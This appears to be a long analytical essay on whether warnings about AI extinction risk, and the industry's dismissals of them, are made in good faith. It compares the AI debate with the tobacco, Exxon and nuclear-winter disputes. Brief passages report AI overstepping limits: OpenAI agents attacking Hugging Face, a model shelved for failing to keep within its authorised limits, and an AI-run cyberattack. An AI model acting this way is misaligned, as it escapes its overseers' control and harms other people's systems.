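Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but said rules should be based on empirical analysis of where AI systems and their abilities were heading. Whether that was prudence or an excuse depends on when it is fair to ask for more evidence before regulating.

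Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, argues that such demands for evidence are often a way to do nothing. Evidence about AI is hard to obtain because laboratory tests cannot reproduce every situation a model will encounter in use, and because the companies that hold much of the data have become less open about it. She adds that AI researchers have close ties to industry, citing a study of a few universities in which 88 per cent of AI faculty had taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Abdalla and Abdalla's figure of 58 per cent is lower because it counts only direct funding. Hiscott accepts that the tobacco comparison has limits, since some AI leaders talk about the dangers themselves, though she mentions the suspicion that they do so to make regulators depend on them.

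Her best evidence comes from S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s. He later wrote that asking for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay", and that guilty parties usually respond this way first. This is an insider's admission about his own industry, but it is unsafe as a general rule because innocent people also ask for proof when accused. Applied without exceptions, the rule would also help campaigners against vaccines or wind farms by excusing them from proving harm.

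How much evidence it is reasonable to require before adopting a rule depends on the rule's cost and the loss it would prevent if the danger is real. The rule saves, on average, that loss multiplied by the probability of the danger, and it is worth having when this saving exceeds its cost. A rule that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion disaster is therefore worthwhile if the danger is more than 1 per cent likely. Somebody who insists on 95 per cent certainty first is behaving as though the rule cost $95 billion.

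The same calculation shows which demands are fair. If the rule would work only one time in ten, it would save a tenth as much, and the danger would have to be more than 10 per cent likely. Critics of SB 1047 could therefore fairly ask whether the audits would prevent anything, even if they accepted that the danger was real. It is also fair to ask where p comes from. When L is human extinction, a legislator could use the formula to justify almost any rule by inventing a probability, so there must be some reason to think that the chance is 5 per cent and not one in a billion. Waiting is sensible when better evidence will arrive soon and the law would be hard to undo, but much less so when the people asking for evidence control access to it.

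One partial remedy for that last problem is to begin with rules that produce evidence. Hiscott proposes that developers register their models, document risky behaviour and report how they deal with it. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025), which Newsom commissioned when he vetoed the bill, similarly recommends that developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. Its leaders, among them Fei-Fei Li, reviewed the histories of tobacco and fossil fuels, in which companies knew more about their products than the public did. They also thought policymakers should consider forecasts and models of harm as well as past harm, though they were uncertain whether the people who fear the most extreme risks are right. Li's critics had accused her of serving an investor, yet she helped lead a group that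 used the tobacco case to support regulation. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to the bill, which relies mainly on disclosure.

An opponent of disclosure rules can still object to their cost or to the loss of trade secrets. But opposing the rules because there isn't enough evidence is circular, since the rules would supply that evidence.

### The claim that AI was no longer a black box

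Andreessen Horowitz made a more serious error in 2023, in evidence to a House of Lords committee's inquiry into large language models. Much of *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* is ordinary policy argument. The firm praised open-source models for giving academics access to the technology, and warned that overbearing regulation would let China take the lead. But it also told the committee that, although advocates of safety rules often call AI models black boxes whose reasoning nobody can see, "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The same sentence appeared in a letter to President Biden that November, signed by LeCun, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen, among others.

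The problem had not been resolved. Researchers were beginning to identify what some parts of small models did, and Anthropic had published a notable result in October 2023, but they could not explain how a large model reached its answers. Neel Nanda, who leads this research at Google DeepMind, called the claim that the problem had been resolved massively against the scientific consensus and said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false, according to Lovely and to If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* If Anyone Builds It is the companion website to a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, so it has a side in the dispute, but far less pessimistic specialists agree about the facts. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda still described AI models as "mysterious black boxes". Amodei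 has written that working out what they are thinking seems to be a task of overriding importance.

This episode comes closer to the old pattern than the argument over extinction does. The claim concerned existing systems, specialists could check it, and they overwhelmingly rejected it. A firm with holdings in nearly 100 AI companies used the claim to tell two governments that one of the main reasons for caution no longer applied.

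There is less evidence that the firm knew it was false. Martin Casado, a partner who had also made the claim at a US Senate forum, conceded under questioning in 2024 that it was untrue. Carmack said that he hadn't proofread the statement and that it was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". As far as the critics behind the website know, nobody has written to either government to correct it. These responses suggest carelessness about the truth, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished from lying because a liar has to keep track of what is true. No public record shows what the person who drafted the sentence believed. Even without proof of a lie, it is fair to say that the firm promoted a false reassurance to prevent regulation.

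### What proof of bad faith would look like

Proving bad faith requires a record of what the speaker or organisation knew and a later public statement that contradicts it. The tobacco files contain both. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette company, wrote in a memo that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug. In 1994 its chief executive told Congress under oath that he believed nicotine was not addictive.

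In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes examined the warming projections that Exxon's scientists had recorded or published between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the method, between 63 and 83 per cent of them correctly predicted the warming that followed. Meanwhile the company was telling newspaper readers that the science was unsettled. ExxonMobil rejects the accusation that it knowingly misled the public. The projections prove that the company had the information and that its own research supported the consensus it publicly questioned, though they don't prove what its executives believed.

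No comparable public evidence, such as a memo or leaked forecast, shows that an AI developer or investor privately concluded that catastrophe was likely while publicly calling it remote. Industry leaders, including Amodei, have often made more alarming public statements than their critics.

Documents show that the same companies have sometimes restricted unwelcome information. In 2024 journalists obtained exit agreements under which former OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the threat. In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings alleging that Meta had shelved research after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta said the study's method was flawed. According to the filings, one employee had worried that keeping the results quiet would make the company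 look like the cigarette makers. Shelving the research for that reason would resemble what tobacco companies did, but the research was about social media, not AI.

No such documents have surfaced for AI, but that is weak evidence that none exist. The tobacco campaign had been running for about forty years before lawsuits opened the companies' files. Still, records that might turn up later cannot support the accusation now.

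Even a leaked email would be harder to interpret than the nicotine memo. If an executive who publicly mocked fears of extinction had privately put the risk at 10 per cent, the email would show insincerity. But the private number would be a guess too, so the email would not show that the company knew of a danger in the way Brown & Williamson knew about nicotine.

### Treating dissent as illegitimate

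The philosophers of science Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed in 2015 that dissent harms the pursuit of knowledge when four conditions hold together: wrongly rejecting the disputed hypothesis would probably have severe consequences; the dissenting research breaks the accepted standards of its field; it accepts risks to the public to spare producers; and the risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people. They had climate science in mind, and the conditions fit it well.

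The AI dispute meets the first condition, since dismissing a real danger of extinction would be as severe an error as anyone could make. The requirement that dissenters break accepted standards is the hardest to apply, because none exist for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. The condition about weighing risks to producers against risks to the public fits part of the SB 1047 campaign, but it also fits any argument that a rule costs too much. As for who bears the risks, investors would die in an extinction along with everybody else. Yampolskiy makes this point jokingly by declaring a conflict of interest, that he would benefit from not being exterminated. In a smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack on hospitals, the victims and the investors would probably be different people. So the test might identify harmful dissent about specific, checkable dangers, but it can't yet do so for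 extinction.

In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) and earlier papers, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that motives, funding and method are not reliable criteria for telling bad dissent from good, because honest critics can have industry money and dishonest ones can follow the rules. They warn that efforts to expose illegitimate dissenters can discourage scientists from raising useful objections. Such efforts can also lead the public to think that its disagreements over policy come from misinformation, when people often disagree because they have different values or distrust the institutions involved.

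There are signs of that discouragement in AI. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, published by Tech Policy Press, gives one person's impression of policy meetings at which people who raise doubts about the technology's power apologise and insist that they aren't sceptics. Sceptics also put pressure on safety researchers. Yampolskiy collected a long list of insults they had used, including "crypto-religious", "paranoid" and "luddite". Where specialists are divided, each group sees the other as the dissenters, and a rule for silencing dissent would mostly favour whoever applied it.

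De Melo-Martín and Intemann's objections don't prevent anyone from correcting a false statement. Brookings could check the jail claim against California's perjury law without knowing what the founders who signed it believed, and Nanda could reject the black-box claim without knowing why Andreessen Horowitz had made it.

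## The charge that alarm about AI is a funded industry

Some sceptics say that donors or companies with a stake in alarm about AI produce or amplify the warnings. This charge covers three claims. The first is that frontier developers warn about their own products to impress customers or to win rules that keep competitors out. The second is that rich donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that directs donations to wherever it expects them to do the most good, paid to create a concern that would otherwise hardly exist. The third is that talk of extinction, whoever it comes from, diverts attention from the harm AI already does. Accusers often make all three claims at once, but each needs its own evidence, and two of them are in tension, because someone who thinks companies warn in order to be regulated can't also treat every warning as an attempt to escape regulation.

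### Warnings that keep competitors out

Andreessen (2023) gave the best-known version of the claim about companies in *Why AI Will Save the World*, two years before he helped to fund Leading the Future. He borrowed from the economist Bruce Yandle, who pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers sold more when the shops were shut. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are researchers who sincerely fear extinction, and the bootleggers are AI chief executives who want the government to approve a few companies and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to restrain the largest American banks and which he says left them much larger.

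Regulation could plausibly favour large companies, because the cost of obeying a rule often doesn't depend on a company's size. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend all of it. The large company would gain on its smaller rivals even though it pays too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) raised this worry in July, after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all proposed regulation, because those companies already have the lawyers and government contacts that a certification process would require.

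Whether AI rules protect large companies from competition depends largely on how lawmakers design them. California's SB 1047 covered only very expensive models, and New York's RAISE Act applied to companies with more than $100 million in revenue, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Neither imposed costs on a typical start-up. In Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation Open Philanthropy, said that rules aimed at the most powerful models burden the richest companies and leave smaller ones free. Critics replied that a licence to build such models would still protect the companies that already build them. Both arguments can be right, because a size threshold spares small companies but imposes the full cost on a rival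 just as it grows large enough to threaten the leaders.

The charge therefore fits some proposals better than others. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to require licences, a rule that an established company could profit from. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners". Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists proposals from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, including mandatory safety testing, which would cost his own company money. He also proposed tighter controls on distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a better one's answers. Those controls could stop people copying dangerous abilities, but they would also protect Anthropic from cheap imitators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body under federal oversight but paid for by the industry, and a regulator that depends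 on the companies it checks is at obvious risk of capture.

Some AI researchers have made the same charge as Andreessen. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, said in 2023 that large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source, according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. Ng doesn't oppose all regulation, and told the Senate in a written statement that rules should become stricter as a product reaches more users. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, agreed with Ng's charge and accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, as Futurism reported. Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which doesn't fit a conspiracy of large technology companies, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). His reply is a good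 answer to the claim that the companies invented the fear, but it doesn't answer Ng's narrower point that they may be exploiting it.

In October 2025 the charge came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI. Clark had published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to 404 Media. Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei rejected the accusation, and LinkedIn co-founder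 Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

LeCun repeated the charge weeks later, when Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher rules, and LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to obtain rules against open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. This version of the accusation is more useful because investigators can check how a particular attack happened.

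The accusers have interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, Meta released its models openly while LeCun worked there, and Sacks invests in technology companies. They also tend to see regulatory capture only in laws they consider too strict. If capture means rules shaped to serve the companies they are meant to restrain, a law that lobbyists have weakened is captured too. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues, who are critics of the industry as a whole, catalogued 27 patterns of corporate capture from research and news reports.

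Most leaders of the largest technology companies play down the risk of extinction from AI, though they would presumably warn of it if such warnings were good for business. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. In July 2026 Huang persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open models, which seems inconsistent with a joint plan to suppress them, though signing a letter commits a company to little. The capture theory best fits Anthropic, the only frontier developer known to have put large sums into a campaign for stricter rules.

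### The donor network

Politico's report described a network of money and personal ties around Open Philanthropy. The foundation paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. They got their posts through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. Fellows worked for Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers. The foundation also gave large grants to the think tanks that advise Washington.

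| Recipient | Grant | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million | before its launch in 2019 |
| The same centre | $42 million | 2021 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | late 2022 |
| First group of Horizon fellows | nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| RAND Corporation, for research on AI risk | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
| RAND Corporation, for biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |

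These grants total about $120 million, roughly 140 times what ExxonMobil gave the Marshall Institute over sixteen years. Not all of the money paid for work on extinction. One grant was for biosecurity, and some researchers at the Georgetown centre focused on present harms. Other new groups appeared in the same period. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found that several had opened within months and that most had links to effective altruism.

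The foundation was also close to the companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dustin Moskovitz, its main donor, invested in Anthropic in 2021, and one of the foundation's officials sat on Anthropic's board. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy, and Levine said that neither the foundation nor its grantees were motivated by money. The promise removes Moskovitz's personal gain, but he still has an interest in the rules Anthropic faces because he will have more to give away if the company prospers.

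Paying for government staff is an established practice in Washington. A 1970 law lets non-profits do it, and Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* describes a scheme, funded largely by Eric Schmidt, that placed at least 24 fellows in government posts. The more serious complaint is about secrecy. In April 2023, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to members of a policy network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the network members to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the document wasn't final. Horizon, by contrast, listed on its website where its fellows worked and what they had done before.

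Concern about AI is much older than the donors' money and extends well beyond the people they fund, which suggests that donors did not create it. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 lecture that machines might eventually take control, and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, was warning about machines that learn by 1960. The mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. Andreessen himself links to an article on Wiener and remarks that the present panic is not the first about AI. Online forums were debating superhuman AI in the 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times. Hinton said in May 2023 that he had recently changed his mind about how well the systems he had studied all his life could reason, according to Fortune (2023). In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else.

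Donors could still have decided whose worries reached Congress, and the evidence for that is better. Alstott testified to a Senate panel in September 2023, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The fellowship's organisers said they didn't screen applicants for their beliefs. But Open Philanthropy wrote, in a document last updated in August 2022, that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also promising ideological diversity. This preference resembles the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner modelled. Its effect is hard to measure, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and senators would have heard about AI in 2023 anyway. The network's influence was also limited, since Congress never passed a licensing law.

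Later versions of the charge have been cruder. In its first television advertisements, in December 2025, Leading the Future told viewers that Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, was "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried". Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was convicted of fraud, had supported effective altruist groups before his arrest in 2022. Popular Information calls the claim inaccurate, because the donations to Bores came from people associated with effective altruism. Neither Bankman-Fried's support for those groups nor these donations show that his money reached Bores, whose campaign for Congress began nearly three years after the arrest.

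### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI used the courts to seek evidence for a similar charge. It suspected that rivals might be behind some of its critics, including Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor and had sued the company. In 2025 it sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One recipient, the San Francisco Foundation, had led a petition asking California's attorney general to block OpenAI's corporate restructuring. Another, Encode, had sponsored SB 53, the state's disclosure law. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reports that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had subpoenaed both the organisation and him personally.

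Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine fact-finding about possible conflicts of interest. It was fair to ask who funds OpenAI's critics. Critics of Leading the Future ask who pays for it, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. But a list of donors would have answered the question, and OpenAI wanted much more. The Midas Project's only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI demanded all his communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Johnston said that if the company had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He also said that insurers had refused to cover his organisation because of the publicity. Some current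 and former OpenAI staff criticised the subpoenas too.

OpenAI won the case against Musk at trial in 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits*, 2026), but that doesn't establish that he paid the company's critics. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small group that expects to have to hand over its correspondence with legislators has a reason to write to them less.

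### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harm?

The claim about distraction mostly comes from people who want more regulation of AI. In 2023, Timnit Gebru and three colleagues, who had written a paper together on the dangers of language models, responded to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. They argued that harm comes from what companies do with AI now, and that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

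Kayser-Bril (2026), writing for the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch, makes a fuller case in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. In early 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. He argues that by talking about the end of civilisation, executives made those problems look small and presented themselves as the only people able to control their creations. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence warning about extinction, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written. He also points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 that none of them observed. He doubts that they conspired and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked.

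The sequence of events is suggestive, but parts of the account are imprecise. Kayser-Bril writes that earlier official documents, including American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. But a White House report from that year described a scenario in which superintelligent machines left humanity extinct, though it concluded that such fears should have little influence on policy. The AI Act passed in 2024 also kept its rules on discrimination and deepfakes. In late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of the Act's duties, but it justified the delay as simplification and help for European business.

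Proponents of the distraction argument claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually while playing down the dangers. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real, since work to remove bias from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

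Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw five news headlines about AI's extinction risk, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. These headlines did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which people rated as more likely than a catastrophe whichever headlines they saw.

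One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, a difference that large would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time, which is borderline by the usual standard. The third and largest study found no such drop. In the first study, headlines about extinction made people think AI slightly more capable of causing present harm.

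The experiments can't show what happens in a legislature. Someone filling in a rating scale can worry more about everything at once, but a committee has a limited number of hearings. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress might act on AI only once before losing interest. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open whether funding and official agendas have shifted.

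Calling extinction risk a "distraction" also assumes an answer to the disputed question of how likely extinction is. If the chance is one in a billion, a hearing on it probably is a distraction, but at one in twenty it would be among the most important hearings a committee could hold. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of AI doomsday, similarly argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

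### What the warnings have cost

A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker loses something by giving it. Hinton gave up his post at Google. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that those who build the technology sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". NDTV reported that his shares had not yet vested. He also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of downplaying how powerful their systems would become, whereas a company that used fear as advertising would exaggerate it. Leaving can bring fame and new work, but these seem worth less than shares in a fast-growing company. These cases are good evidence that Hinton and Coxon are sincere, and weaker evidence that their former employers are.

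OpenAI also paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and in September 2026 Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests. A company whose warnings were only publicity would be unlikely to give up a product for them. But a company that had never thought about extinction might also hold back a model that could break into other people's computers, for fear of lawsuits and investigations. OpenAI's decisions show that it takes its models' misbehaviour seriously, but they are much weaker evidence that its executives expect a catastrophe.

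Amodei's call to slow down, in an essay that September, is harder to interpret. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, because the other two steps require its rivals to agree. Someone trying to protect a leading position would like a slowdown that applied to everyone, but so would someone who sincerely feared disaster, since a company that stopped alone might be overtaken by a less careful rival. Employees and co-founders of the leading companies had also asked the US government in July to coordinate a global slowdown.

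Meanwhile the companies keep building and raising money. In 2023, within months of Amodei signing the statement on extinction, Anthropic was arranging an investment of up to $4 billion from Amazon. In September 2026, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Andreessen advises watching what such people do and ignoring what they say. He suggests that some of them enjoy the importance that danger gives their work, and quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin.

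AI developers defend their work by saying that somebody else would build the technology anyway. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote privately to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A few months earlier he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no product to advertise then, but he had a reason to agree with Musk, who shared the fear and became one of OpenAI's main backers. By November 2023 Altman said he didn't think people would go extinct. He may have changed his mind, or found optimism more useful as his company grew, but he wasn't emphasising the danger to sell the product.

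Tobacco companies' internal files showed executives privately acknowledging dangers they denied in public. Proof of bad faith about AI risk would be the reverse, an executive privately dismissing the danger while warning the public about it. Musk's lawsuit made years of OpenAI's correspondence public, and nothing of that kind seems to have emerged.

### Both sides cite the cigarette makers

People who fear a catastrophe compare sceptical companies to the cigarette makers, as Max Tegmark did in 2024. Kayser-Bril makes the same comparison, but with the companies that sound worried. In December 1953, he writes, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to the evidence on smoking by demanding more research. He thinks AI executives instead publicise dangers that nobody has shown to exist, but for the same purpose of avoiding rules about the harm their products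 do now. Swoboda and colleagues see the fact that tobacco and energy executives usually minimised risk as a reason to doubt that executives who emphasise risk are following an industry strategy.

By 2000 Philip Morris, the leading American cigarette company, had publicly accepted that smoking causes cancer, and it backed the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes. Its rivals called the law the Marlboro Monopoly Act, because limits on advertising would make it harder to take customers from the leading brand. Philip Morris therefore fits Andreessen's description of a bootlegger, someone who supports regulation in order to profit from it. But the company was right about cancer whatever its motives, and doctors knew that from decades of studies independent of the company. Researchers have no comparable studies of extinction from AI, which is one reason people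 on both sides spend so much time on each other's motives.

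## Earlier disputes over risks that could not be tested

Smoking had already killed many people when cigarette companies began to dispute the evidence, and the planet was already warming when the Marshall Institute's founders blamed the sun. Researchers could compare smokers with non-smokers, and one decade's temperatures with another's. Nobody can make such comparisons for an AI catastrophe, so earlier disputes about dangers that had not yet materialised may be a better guide. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists argued over whether a nuclear war would freeze the planet, whether genetically altered bacteria might escape and spread disease, and whether a missile shield could work.

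### Questions that science can't answer

In *Science and trans-science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg called such questions trans-scientific, meaning that they can be stated in the language of science, as questions of fact, but science can't answer them. Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, a centre of American reactor research.

One of his examples was the effect of very weak radiation on mice. A high dose of X-rays, 30 roentgens, doubles the natural mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, about what regulators then allowed the public each year, would raise the rate by half a per cent. Confirming so small a rise with 95 per cent confidence would take about eight billion mice.

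Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers list the ways a reactor could fail, multiply the failure rates of the parts, and get a number such as one in ten million per reactor per year. Testing that number would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Weinberg distrusted such estimates, partly because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every kind of failure. The record since then supports him. The world's power reactors have run for very roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at his illustrative rate the chance of even one catastrophe would be about 1 in 500, yet Chernobyl and Fukushima both happened. The comparison is rough because reactor designs differ.

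The mouse experiment is impractical only because it is too expensive. Weinberg thought science could not answer some other questions because people are too variable to predict, as when President Kennedy had to guess what Khrushchev would do over Cuba, and others because the answer depends on values. The risk of an AI catastrophe raises all three difficulties, since nobody can run repeated trials, the outcome depends on how companies and governments behave, and no measurement can settle how much risk is acceptable.

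An untested danger isn't always trans-scientific. During the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen. His colleagues could answer by calculation because they had a good theory of how nuclei fuse and how hot gas loses energy. AI researchers have no comparably good theory of how a machine much more capable than people would behave.

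A correspondent soon pointed out in a letter to the same journal, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet. Nobody can be sure in advance which kind a question is. This matters for AI because someone who expects an answer soon has a better reason to wait for it.

Weinberg thought that scientists' one essential duty in such disputes was to make clear where the science ends. He complained that in the argument over weak radiation, neither the two best-known critics of the nuclear industry nor their opponents would admit that the question was unresolvable. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun do better by this standard, since both call estimates of the chance of AI doom a wild guess.

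Weinberg also noticed that a remote possibility seems more plausible once people discuss it in public. Similarly, in the AI Impacts survey, naming loss of control as the cause of a disaster doubled the median estimate. Weinberg still valued public debate, which he thought had helped make American reactors safer than Soviet ones. Soviet reactors had no containment shells until shortly before he wrote.

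### Nuclear winter in 1983

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan published *Nuclear winter* in *Science*. They had studied volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and Martian dust storms, according to *Physics Today*. They adapted their models to smoke from burning cities, a subject that Paul Crutzen and John Birks had raised the year before.

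Their baseline was a war of 5,000 megatons, roughly half the explosive power of the two superpowers' strategic weapons. They assumed that about 4 per cent of the fuel burnt in cities would turn into smoke and that rain would immediately wash out 25 to 50 per cent of it, so 1,000 tonnes of burnt fuel would leave 20 to 30 tonnes of smoke in the air. They then calculated how much sunlight the smoke would block and how far the ground would cool, using sunlight averaged over the year and a one-dimensional model, which represents the atmosphere as a single column of air. They modelled land and ocean separately.

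For wars of several thousand megatons, they found that daylight could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures could reach between −15 and −25 °C. In the baseline case, land was at about −20 °C after a month, and temperatures stayed below average for 300 days. Even 100 megatons might bring months of frost if the bombs fell on city centres. They called their results "necessarily imprecise".

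Scientists criticised the model for having only one dimension, ignoring climate feedbacks and crudely representing how rain removes smoke, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from a Johns Hopkins laboratory that does defence research. The single dimension matters most for the temperatures, because a model of one column of air over land leaves out the heat that winds would carry from the slowly cooling oceans to the continents.

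Two climate scientists in Colorado used a three-dimensional model that included winds and oceans, and reported much milder results in *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986). They estimated that a summer war would cool the northern continents by about 10 to 15 degrees on average, for weeks rather than most of a year. They thought this was closer to a nuclear autumn than a winter, though still serious.

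### Critics with motives and critics with evidence

The Marshall Institute's physicists and people close to them also attacked the theory. In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, a November article in the Wall Street Journal, Russell Seitz (1986) wrote that the theory was dead and belonged with the "Energy Crisis" and the "Population Bomb". He was a cousin of the institute's Frederick Seitz, but that doesn't show that the institute was involved in the article. He opened it with Sagan's own statement that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than others.

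Teller, by then the leading figure at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that Teller didn't deny that a war might cool the planet, but argued that there was too much uncertainty to know. He had a scientific point, but he also had a conflict of interest, because his laboratory stood to gain from the arms build-up that nuclear winter called into question.

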